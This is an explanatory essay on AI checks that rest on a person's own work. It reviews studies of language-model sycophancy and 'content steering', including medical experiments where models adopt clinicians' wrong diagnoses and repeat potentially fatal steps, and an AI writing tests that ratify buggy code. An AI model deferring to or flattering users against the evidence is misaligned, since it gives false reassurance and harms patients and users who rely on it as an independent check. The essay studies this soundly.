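Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but a programmer writes the rule as "more than £50". An AI that sees only the code can conclude that delivery is charged on a £50 order. It then writes a test to check that the charge is applied, and the test passes. The AI could write a hundred more tests this way, covering every line of the program, and none would reveal the mistake.

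This resembles the Air Canada crew's second calculation, in which the old and new results agreed because they shared an error. The test can also make the bug harder to remove. If another programmer later corrects the rule to "£50 or more", the test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake.

Tests based on existing code can still reveal crashes and warn programmers when a later change alters behaviour that was right. But to check whether the code does what the shop promised, the AI needs the written rule. It could then test for free delivery at exactly £50, and the test would correctly fail, provided that the AI follows the rule over the code.

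## How a person's stated conclusion changes a language model's answer

A person's stated conclusion can lead a language model to a wrong answer even when the model has all the evidence. Suppose the note about the woman with the headache now mentions the blood thinner and the fall, but ends with the clinician's diagnosis of migraine. A model might suggest a bleed inside the skull if given only the findings, but be less likely to do so when the note includes the diagnosis.

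Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user whether or not the user is right. Giving the model the right answer doesn't fully prevent it. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials in which users made false medical claims to five open-weight (downloadable) models. When a user disputed a correct answer, the models switched to the false claim in 7.0% of trials. They still switched in 6.3% when their instructions contained the verified answer.

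### Why a model might agree

One explanation is that developers have trained models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Another is that models reuse text that stands out. They write by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a diagnosis already in the conversation can become more likely to appear in the answer. A model may also treat a clinician's opinion as evidence. This is often sensible, since an experienced clinician who has examined the patient is more likely to be right than a random guess. It is a fault only if the model gives the opinion too much weight.

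Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models agree in order to please. They gave four recent models factual questions along with a user's wrong answer, and told the models in the instructions either that the user would see the reply or that only a private grader would. The wrong answer shifted the models' answers about equally in both cases. The models followed a wrong claim more often when the prompt attributed it to a reliable source instead of the user, and they followed it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose.

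Models therefore seem to treat a user's claim on a factual question mostly as information. The test can't rule out that training for approval created this habit, because a habit learned that way could persist even with no user to please. The tendency to please users may also matter more on questions of opinion. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that seven models gave users more agreeable or non-committal answers on moral and opinion questions than when they evaluated the same material independently.

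Some evidence suggests that salient text also affects a model's answer. In a study of diagnosis, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), researchers either repeated a finding the model already had or inserted irrelevant text. Neither added diagnostic information, but the model's next response differed between the two in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

These causes are hard to separate inside a model. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to zero in each of two small open models. They chose the weights using only examples of sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a user's opinion enters the model's processing several layers before the model retrieves an answer,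 and then biases the retrieval. That doesn't fit well with the idea that the model works out the right answer and then hides it to be polite.

It is also hard to say how much weight an expert's opinion deserves. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models all the findings in 1,035 cases, asked for a diagnosis, and then presented a wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. On the 600 cases from medical exams, average accuracy was 51.5% after the neighbours' opinion and 29.8% after the clinicians'. In a control test with one model, GPT-5-mini, the researchers changed only the description of the source, and accuracy was still lower with clinicians (64.9%) than with neighbours (71.8%).

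A clinician's opinion should count for more than a neighbour's, so some difference in the models' answers is reasonable. Because the clinicians in this comparison were always wrong, even a model that trusted clinicians to a sensible degree would have scored badly. But a model is a poor check on a clinician if it already has all the findings and gives up a correct diagnosis without receiving any new ones, as these models often did.

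### Sixty-one cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed medical experiment of this kind. It uses the term content steering for a model's adoption of a clinician's diagnoses or recommendations beyond what it would have produced alone. The paper distinguishes this from open agreement, such as "you're right", which a clinician can see. A clinician may not notice that an apparently independent list of diagnoses contains their own suggestions.

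They took 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between January 2024 and January 2026 and removed the doctors' reasoning from the case descriptions. They then tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before it answered. Each configuration had to produce a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a list of next steps under three conditions:

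- **Model alone:** the model received only the case description.
- **Expert reasoning added:** it also received a clinician's list of diagnoses, which included the correct one, and appropriate next steps.
- **Misleading reasoning added:** it received the same list without the correct diagnosis, along with next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose.

When the prompt included a clinician's reasoning, Lopez and colleagues instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. They ran every case 20 times in each condition, which gave 1,220 answers per condition for each configuration.

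With expert reasoning, the correct diagnosis appeared in the model's list more often in all 21 configurations. The average gain was 20.4 percentage points, and it ranged from 9.2 for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning to 44.2 for Qwen3 without reasoning. With misleading reasoning, the correct diagnosis appeared less often, by an average of 5.4 points. The fall was statistically significant in 14 configurations. Its size varied widely:

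| Configuration | Change after misleading reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | −11.7 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 |

The average of 5.4 is a poor estimate for a typical product, because eight of the 21 configurations are versions of two Claude models. Penda Health's AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, the model that lost the most. AI Consult also received the clinician's diagnosis with the notes, but its instructions were different and its cases were much more ordinary.

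The misleading clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, and this alone led some models to leave it out too. The clinician did not hide any findings or argue for a wrong diagnosis.

### Why echoing inflates the gain

The average gain of 20.4 points overstates how much the expert's reasoning improved the models' reasoning. The expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model that copied the whole list would score 100% without reasoning. The models clearly copied some of it. They shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician in 65.8% of answers when working alone and in 93.5% after seeing the expert's list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues say they can't separate better reasoning from echoing in this condition.

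For an AI check, the loss from a misleading list matters more than the gain from a correct one, because a clinician who has already listed the right diagnosis doesn't need a check to find it. The check is useful when the right diagnosis is missing, as in the misleading condition. In that condition, GPT-5 without reasoning still named the correct diagnosis in 65.1% of answers, compared with 75.5% when it worked alone. It would therefore catch most of these omissions, but about a seventh fewer than if it hadn't seen the clinician's list.

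### Harmful next steps

Lopez and colleagues also examined whether the models repeated the misleading clinician's next steps. Clinicians rated how badly each step could harm the patient, and 246 steps carried some risk. The table shows the share that appeared in at least one of a model's 20 answers to the case:

| Possible harm | Number of steps | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
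|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 99 | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 61 | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 27 | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

These figures are higher than the risk in a single answer. A step with a 10% chance of appearing in any one answer has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20. Models might also have suggested some of the steps without a clinician's prompting. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average overlap with the harmful steps was at most half a percentage point higher than when the model worked alone, so the clinician probably contributed little to its 39%. For GPT-4o, the overlap was 34.2 percentage points higher than when it worked alone.

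### Longer reasoning

Some models lost fewer points after misleading input when they reasoned more before answering. GPT-5's loss fell from 10.4 points without reasoning to between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings, and Qwen3's fell from 11.7 to 3.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern, losing 1.6 to 4.9 points across its settings.

A second experiment suggests that longer reasoning can also make a model less likely to change its answer when challenged. Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose a final diagnosis and then presented a clinician's argument against it. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right. An ideal model would always switch to the correct diagnosis and never to the wrong one.

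| Configuration | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-5 with reasoning rarely changed a correct diagnosis, but it also kept a wrong one nearly three-quarters of the time. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis almost every time.

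Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis had opposite effects on two models, which would be hard for a clinician to predict. GPT-5 without reasoning switched to the wrong diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and in 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often when the clinician gave reasons (42.9%) than when the clinician only asserted the diagnosis (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that explicit reasons may have led Claude to examine the claim more critically, but they did not test this.

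### Majority filtering and stated uncertainty

Models often repeated a harmful step in some answers but not in others. Lopez and colleagues therefore tried a majority filter, which runs a case through a model 20 times and keeps only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. The share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share of severely harmful steps fell from 41.0% to 9.7%. The filter kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps and removed 20.5%.

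These reductions overstate the benefit over a single answer, because the starting figures count any step that appeared at least once in 20 runs. The filter also removes only errors that vary between runs. All 20 runs use the same misleading prompt, so an error that the prompt causes in most of them will remain. After filtering, GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps, and LLaMA-3.3-70B repeated 33.3%.

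Another remedy was to tell the model that the clinician might be wrong. Lopez and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They described the user as an inexperienced clinician in the model's instructions, added a statement of low confidence to the clinician's reasoning, or did both. Each approach helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recover the correct diagnoses they had lost to misleading input, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved. The models still benefited from expert input, which matters because nobody knows in advance which clinicians are right.

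These changes also cut the share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in most of their answers, from 24.2% to 1.2%. They were less effective against potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these at least once without the changes and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them.

Stated uncertainty affects models outside medicine as well. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on 42,000 factual questions and 21 ways of phrasing a user's opinion. "I am not very sure that the answer is X" changed the models' answers least. A clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to add such a warning. Lopez and colleagues added it to good and bad reasoning alike in their experiment, and software could do the same automatically.

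Claimed expertise has less consistent effects. Seo and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether users called themselves experts. Ping and colleagues found that when a user disputed a correct answer, the odds of the model switching were 2.6 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson. The questions may explain the difference, because a medical degree is more relevant to a disputed treatment than a claim of expertise is to a trivia question.

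### The clinicians were simulated

In the main experiment by Lopez and colleagues, a fifth-year medical student compiled the expert reasoning from the published case discussions and drafted the misleading steps. An experienced clinician reviewed both, but no practising clinician took part as a user. The resulting text was short and well organised. Real clinicians' entries are messier, and their mistakes may differ from those a researcher invents.

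A smaller test used the entries that 28 real clinicians had made on six cases in an earlier study. The share of the model's answers that shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's list rose from 8.3% to 79.4% after the model saw that list. This shows that real entries can steer a model too, but the test included only GPT-4o, the model most easily steered in the main experiment.

Some models may have been trained on the published cases, which would probably have helped them keep the correct diagnosis, so the true losses could be larger. Lopez and colleagues didn't study what clinicians did with the answers, so their results show how often a model repeats a harmful suggestion but not how often a patient would receive it.

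### When real users bring their own mistakes

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked sixty people with little experience of chatbots to rank items by importance in imaginary survival scenarios. They ranked the items alone, discussed the task with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. Each person did two tasks before a short training course and two after it.

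The researchers compared the top six items with an expert ranking. On average, 2.2 of the six items a participant first chose did not belong in the top six. GPT-4o's recommendations contained about one more wrong item for every four more in the participant's first ranking.

Koyuturk and colleagues also measured error carryover, the share of a user's wrong items that reappear in the AI's advice. They scored rankings from 0 to 1, with more weight on the top places. With overall overlap held constant, advice that repeated all of a person's wrong items scored about 0.39 lower than advice that repeated none. People's final rankings scored only about 0.09 lower in the same comparison.

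Some of this relationship is automatic, because wrong items lower the advice's score wherever they came from. The researchers also didn't ask GPT-4o to rank the items without a user's input, and some wrong items may look important to both people and AI. Error carryover therefore includes both mistakes that GPT-4o took from the user and mistakes it would have made anyway. Lopez and colleagues subtract what the model produces alone when they measure content steering.

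All participants watched a video that introduced AI and warned about sycophancy. One group then learned general techniques for writing clear prompts. The other learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for critical evaluation and request evidence. The second course did not reduce error carryover compared with the first, but it made GPT-4o less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had, with odds about a quarter of those in the first group.

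The reported analyses show less copying of positions, but they don't show the significant improvement in the AI's advice that the abstract describes. Neither course had a detectable effect on the accuracy of people's final rankings. The group that learned about sycophancy had also started with more closely copied rankings, so some of its improvement may have been a return to normal. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o repeated items because they were prominent in the conversation, not because of sycophancy. That would explain why the wrong items stayed in the advice even when their order changed, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

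### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and more recent models vary widely. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78%. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. The suggestion was correct in half of the questions, so Opus 5's resistance also made it reject many useful corrections. When instructions against sycophancy made models less willing to follow the user, the models also became less willing to follow reliable sources.

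Anthropic, which makes both models, reports that sycophancy in Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. That doesn't contradict the 78%, because the company used a different measure and Shapira and colleagues didn't test the older model. Differences between models can also be misleading. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model changes its answer only if the user's influence is stronger than the model's initial preference for that answer. A newer model may change its answers less often because it has learned more of the correct ones, even if it gives the user's opinion as much weight as before. It could then still be easy to sway on the hard cases where a person most needs a check.

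Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models, including Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed conversations with and without one line of disagreement from the user, so that any difference came from that line. On moral questions, they ranked the models by how far each moved when a user stated the opposite opinion, and again by how far each moved when a user only challenged the answer. Across the ten models in the main analysis, the two rankings were almost unrelated. GPT-5-mini moved by 38.1 points after a fairly confident opinion but only 4.7 after a mild challenge. A model that keeps its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" may therefore still change it when the user states a conclusion, such as "I think it's a migraine".

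The tests also included arithmetic problems, where a change of answer could be a correction or a mistake. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work, and when a user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A simple count of changed answers would not show this difference.

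A language model has more opportunities to give way to a user in a longer conversation. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight models over ten turns, five from each side, on topics such as work, health and family. The models gave sycophantic answers in 26.2% to 64.4% of the conversations designed to test for them, and 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply. The researchers favoured scenarios that an earlier test model had failed, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

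Instructions to put accuracy first helped considerably, lowering GPT-6 Astra's rate from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in a separate set of conversations about users' feelings and choices, its rate of cold or dismissive replies rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. That increase may be acceptable in a tool that checks prescriptions, provided its tone doesn't lead clinicians to ignore it.

### What agreement is worth

Steering makes an AI's agreement weaker evidence that the person is right. Suppose a user is 70% confident in an answer to a yes-or-no question. An AI that judges independently is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, gives the user's new odds of being right:

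**Odds after agreement = odds before × (chance that the AI agrees if the user is right ÷ chance that it agrees if the user is wrong)**

The user starts with odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.3. The independent AI agrees with a right answer 80% of the time and with a wrong one 20%. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds by four, to about 9.3, which is a confidence of 90%.

Suppose the AI echoes the user half the time and judges independently the other half. It then agrees with a right answer 90% of the time (50% from echoing plus half of 80% from judging) and with a wrong answer 60% of the time (50% plus half of 20%). Its agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by only 1.5, which justifies raising confidence from 70% to 78%. If the AI always echoed the user, its agreement would leave confidence at 70%.

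The table shows what would happen over 100 such questions:

| Outcome | Independent AI | AI that echoes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| User right, AI agrees | 56 | 63 |
| User right, AI disagrees | 14 | 7 |
| User wrong, AI disagrees | 24 | 12 |
| User wrong, AI agrees (incorrect reassurance) | 6 | 18 |
| AI's overall accuracy | 80% | 75% |

Echoing triples the cases of incorrect reassurance and halves the number of mistakes the AI catches, but it lowers accuracy by only five points, so this AI would score almost as well as the independent one on an accuracy test. It disagrees half as often, but its disagreement is just as informative because it disagrees only when it has assessed the case independently. In both columns, the user is wrong in about 63% of the cases where the AI disagrees.

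The 90% figure also assumes that the user and the AI don't tend to fail on the same questions, as dependent checks do.

The same calculation roughly applies to the arguments in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis 100% of the time when the clinician was right and 97% when the clinician was wrong. A clinician who was 70% confident before GPT-4o switched should be about 71% confident afterwards. GPT-5 with reasoning was roughly four times as likely to switch to a right diagnosis as to a wrong one, so a switch would be much better evidence that the clinician was right, although it usually would not switch even when the clinician was right.

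## How research on human-AI teams treats the source of the input

An AI's agreement is weaker evidence if its answer rests on the person's own work, so researchers who study human-AI teams need to know what the AI received and from whom. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2023 that research on trust in automation had mostly concerned aids that work from raw information. If so, the field's main models and experiments may be a poor guide to how people use an aid that checks their own work.

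### The four-stage model

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which has shaped decades of research, sorts what a machine can do for a person into four functions: information acquisition (gathering data), information analysis (working out what the data mean), decision and action selection (choosing what to do) and action implementation (doing it). A machine can perform each function to any degree, from not at all to fully. Designers can use the framework to decide what to automate and how far, mainly by considering how each option would affect people's performance.

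The table applies it to three checks. The last column isn't part of the framework.

| Check | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action | Whose work the AI receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill scanner, robot fills the bottle | Automatic | Automatic | Partly automatic | Manual | A robot's |
| Pill scanner, Sarah fills the bottle | Automatic | Automatic | Partly automatic | Manual | Sarah's |
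| AI check on a clinical note | Mostly manual | Automatic | Partly automatic | Manual | The clinician's |

The two pill scanners get the same description, but only the photograph in Sarah's pharmacy can show a mistake a person made when filling the bottle.

The framework is more informative about the clinical note. "Manual acquisition" implies that a person supplies the input, so the input may contain human error. But the term doesn't specify whether the clinician copied a temperature from a thermometer or decided which symptoms to record, and these tasks can lead to different mistakes.

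The four functions also form a sequence that ends in action, while a check begins after a person has done some of the work. Sarah has chosen and counted out the pills before the scanner acquires any information. A clinician who writes "migraine" in a note has finished an analysis, and that conclusion becomes data for the AI's analysis. A designer could show this by drawing one sequence for the person and another for the machine, with an arrow from the person's output to the machine's input. The framework allows this but doesn't require it for classifying a system.

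### When a person and an aid judge the same evidence

In a typical experiment, the person and the aid each judge the same evidence, and the person then combines the two judgments. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people images made of blue and orange dots and asked which colour was more common. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the split was close. In some trials, participants had an aid that was right 93% of the time.

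The researchers compared participants' results with seven ways of combining two judgments. They measured sensitivity, or d′, the ability to tell the two kinds of image apart. A d′ of 0 is chance and 5 is nearly perfect. If the person and the aid judge independently, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of:

**d′ (together) = √(d′ (person)² + d′ (aid)²)**

A person who is right 77% of the time could be right about 95% of the time by combining their judgments with this aid's in the ideal way. If they instead tossed a coin whenever the two disagreed, they would be right only 85% of the time, less often than if they always copied the aid. Bartlett and McCarley found that participants came closest to the two least efficient of the seven strategies.

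A participant who mistakes a blue image for an orange one doesn't change the dots that the aid analyses. The formula relies on this separation. If the aid worked from the participant's answer, the two judgments would no longer be independent, and the formula would overstate what the participant and the aid could achieve together.

Some models of these tasks include the order of the judgments. In the contingent criterion model, the aid goes first, and the person then needs less evidence to say "yes" if the aid's judgment is "yes". But the aid always judges the original evidence, so the model can't represent an answer that the person has already given. Researchers have also varied whether the person, rather than the aid, has access to raw data. In some of the experiments that Bartlett and McCarley cite, participants saw only the aid's signal, without raw data to compare it with.

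### Checking an aid against its source data

People who can see the raw data can use it to catch an aid's mistakes. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested how well people do this. The researchers trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, 42 of the students received a diagnosis from an automated aid, and the other 14 had to find the cause themselves.

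Students with the aid could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and history graphs. The researchers warned them that the aid wasn't perfect and told them to check before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the next one wrong.

Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, but those who missed it didn't slow down.

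In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid. Six of them hadn't checked everything. The other five had, but only one of them knew that the readings contradicted the aid. The other four couldn't correctly report what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much lower.

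The numbers are small, but both experiments suggest that people can look at contradictory evidence without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The Emirates captain did something similar when he compared 265 knots with 225 and said "yes". Having seen the aid fail before seems to help. Of the 44 students who had already seen it make a mistake, two followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

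The students could at least go back to sound evidence, because the readings came from the simulated system and a student's misjudgement couldn't alter them, whereas a clinician who rereads their own note after an AI approves it has only what they wrote to go back to.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even when the AI sees the raw evidence itself, a person may give its answer too much weight by forgetting that they have both seen the same evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this with 227 professional radiologists, who judged chest X-rays from the image alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the image. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

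The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, whereas the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explained this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information when the two overlapped. In the researchers' model, the second error explains why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse, because someone who only gives good advice too little weight still gains from it, though less than they could.

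Suppose 5% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist and an AI each put one patient's chance at 30%, based entirely on the same faint shadow. Together, their readings still support only a 30% chance. If the readings were independent, they would justify an estimate of about 78%, since each is well above the 5% starting point. A radiologist who treats them as independent could therefore diagnose the condition on weak evidence.

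People also use AI badly for other reasons. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, describes another experiment, in which fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Most of the problem there was that people were overconfident in their own information.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out mathematically when double counting does more harm than the AI's advice does good. One of their illustrations is a physician who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes key test results into account, and so counts those results twice. Their model measures the overlap as:

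**λ = pieces of the AI's evidence that the person already has ÷ all of the AI's evidence**

Suppose a physician has ten equally informative pieces of evidence about a patient, and her general knowledge is worth another ten. An AI gives her an estimate based on five pieces. The table shows how her average squared error would change compared with working alone, according to the formulas in the paper:

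| Pieces she already has | λ | If she treats the AI as independent | If she allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | −20% | −20% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −13.6% | −14.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | +5.6% | −1.4% |

In the bottom row, the AI's advice contains a little new information, but the physician would do better not to see it unless she could allow for the overlap. In the model, someone who double counts always benefits from the AI if less than half of its evidence is familiar. If more than half is familiar, a weak AI makes the person's judgment worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves it. At an overlap of 0.8, this physician's AI would need more than 12 pieces of evidence to improve on her own judgment, and by then the AI alone would do better than the two of them together.

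An AI that knows about a patient only from the physician's note has an overlap of 1, the maximum. In the model, a physician who treats the AI's answer as independent can only do worse. That conclusion is too strong for real AI checks, because in the model both parties average their evidence and neither can understand it better than the other. The AI tool in Nairobi had only the clinician's notes, yet it drew attention to a heart rate whose importance she had missed.

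Amin and colleagues present a theory without new data. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues varied only what the radiologists received. The AI always read the X-ray itself, so no radiologist's mistake could affect its prediction. The clinical history was partly human-processed, since it included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, but it went only to the radiologist. Giving it to the AI might improve the predictions, but it would also increase the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's and let the treating doctor's suspicions influence both readings.

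### Models that include the source

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) deals with the source of the input more directly. It describes a person and an AI as sharing a control loop, in which they take in the current state of a task, compare it with a goal and act to close the gap, as a technician does when regulating an oven. Schrills and Franke say the four-stage model treats the human "largely as the non-automated remainder of the loop", whereas theirs describes what each party contributes at every step.

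They divide inputs into machine data, such as sensor readings, logs and database records, and human information, such as context, intentions and interpretations. Their reason is that people usually can't pass on what they sense without interpreting it. In emergency care, for example, software might use health records to predict how many staff a patient will need, while a nurse knows that the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need more help.

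This is similar to the distinction between raw information and human-processed input, but not identical. The scanner's photograph of Sarah's bottle is machine data, though it shows her work. A clinician's note stored in a database could also count as machine data, even if the clinician chose every word. The categories sort information by which party contributes it to the task, so they can hide who originally produced it.

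Schrills and Franke also define "input adequacy", which exists when the person and the machine together have "a sufficient amount of sufficiently correct information" for the task. They distinguish actual adequacy from how adequate the input seems. A person or machine that detects a shortfall can add information or ask for more. For example, users of COVID-19 exposure apps added information when they considered masks and ventilation, which the apps' risk scores left out.

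Those users knew what was missing. But when the nurse types 85 kilograms instead of 58, the input is wrong and seems fine to everyone, so nobody tries to correct it. The framework can describe this situation but doesn't predict when it will arise. Schrills and Franke call the framework a conceptual tool, not "a fully validated predictive theory", and leave later studies to test whether its concepts predict what users do.

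### A simulation of who goes first

A person's work can affect an AI only if the person goes first. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, compared different orders in a computer simulation. A simulated human and a simulated AI each make a long series of small decisions, each either adequate (1) or inadequate (0). An agent's next decision is adequate if the average of its last few is at least 0.5. The human's average gives recent decisions more weight, while the AI's weights them all equally. Whichever agent goes second starts from some of the other's decisions.

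Suppose the AI averages over five decisions, counting an adequate one as 1 and an inadequate one as 0. If it inherits three adequate decisions and two inadequate ones, the average is 0.6, and all its later decisions will be adequate. If just one of the three adequate decisions had been inadequate, the average would be 0.4, and all its later decisions would be inadequate.

The simulation's highest scores came when a strong human went first and the AI followed. When the AI followed a weak human, it did slightly better if it ignored the human's work and made each decision at random. When the AI went first, the results got worse as the human had to take over more of its decisions.

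These results follow largely from the simulation's rules, as Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge. The simulated AI can't examine evidence or correct an earlier decision. It continues a person's work without checking it, so the finding that AI should follow a strong human doesn't mean that AI is good at checking one. A check is most useful when the person is wrong, and this AI would then repeat the error. Real language models behave only partly like this, since they often named the right diagnosis despite a clinician's misleading list.

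The paper is also unclear about how much of the human's work the AI should inherit. The main results favour inheriting many decisions from a strong human, but in a later sensitivity analysis, scores are highest when the AI inherits only two to four.

Sen and Jakkaraju also tried the idea on real data, using 33,860 mergers and acquisitions to predict how share prices would react to a deal's announcement. In the "expert-first" version, they chose five deal characteristics from existing theory, and software fitted models to three at a time. In the "machine-first" version, the software searched all seven available characteristics and every pairing of them.

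Nine of the ten expert-first models predicted later deals better than the machine-first model, but only three of the comparisons were statistically significant. None of the models beat a simple forecast that used the past average for every deal. These results weakly support putting the expert first, and they don't show what happens when the expert is wrong.

### How large the gap is

In the experiments with coloured dots, life-support faults and chest X-rays, the aid's input didn't depend on the participant's judgment, so all of them fit Kim and colleagues' description. In a review of the field, *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) identify two main research gaps: the difficulty of aligning AI with human values and objectives, and the failure to make full use of AI as a team member. Neither gap is about who supplies the AI's input, which also suggests that the question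 has received little attention. A handful of studies can't establish what a whole field has "primarily" done, but Kim and colleagues' claim seems reasonable for experiments on trust and reliance.

Researchers and accident investigators had already studied machines that work from people's output. NIST did so directly in fingerprint tests published in 2012. By 2011, accident investigators had traced wrong weights through cockpit software. Studies of electronic prescribing had examined alerts on the prescriptions that people enter. Much older medical programs suggested diagnoses from findings that a doctor had chosen and typed in, so two doctors who entered different findings for the same patient could get different suggestions.

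Most of this work did not measure how people respond when software wrongly confirms their input. NIST recorded how often the software found the right person, not whether examiners trusted the software more after it appeared to confirm their markings. The accident reports reconstruct individual cases, so they can't show how often a false confirmation changes someone's mind. The prescribing experiment comes closest because it measured how many errors people made when an alert was wrong or missing, but its published error rates don't separate people who had already made a mistake from those who hadn't.

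The gap is therefore narrower than Kim and colleagues' wording might suggest. Few researchers had tested how people respond when an AI checks their mistaken work and tells them it is right. The 2023 mental rotation experiment did test this, but it didn't compare human-processed input with raw input, so it can't show whether a false confirmation has a different effect when the AI's input comes from the person.

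The group's later work with pharmacists, including Kim et al. (2025), doesn't make that comparison either, because the participants hadn't filled the bottles themselves.

A small change to the mental rotation task could provide the missing comparison. In half the trials, the AI would identify the picture the student had picked, as before. In the other half, it would solve the original puzzle itself and report whether its answer matched the student's. The researchers could set the AI to confirm wrong answers equally often in both halves and tell students which check they were getting. If students kept their wrong answers equally often in both halves, the source of the input would matter mainly because it affects how often an AI confirms a mistake. Otherwise, it would also matter because it changes how people respond to the confirmation.

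## Ways to make a check less dependent on the person it checks

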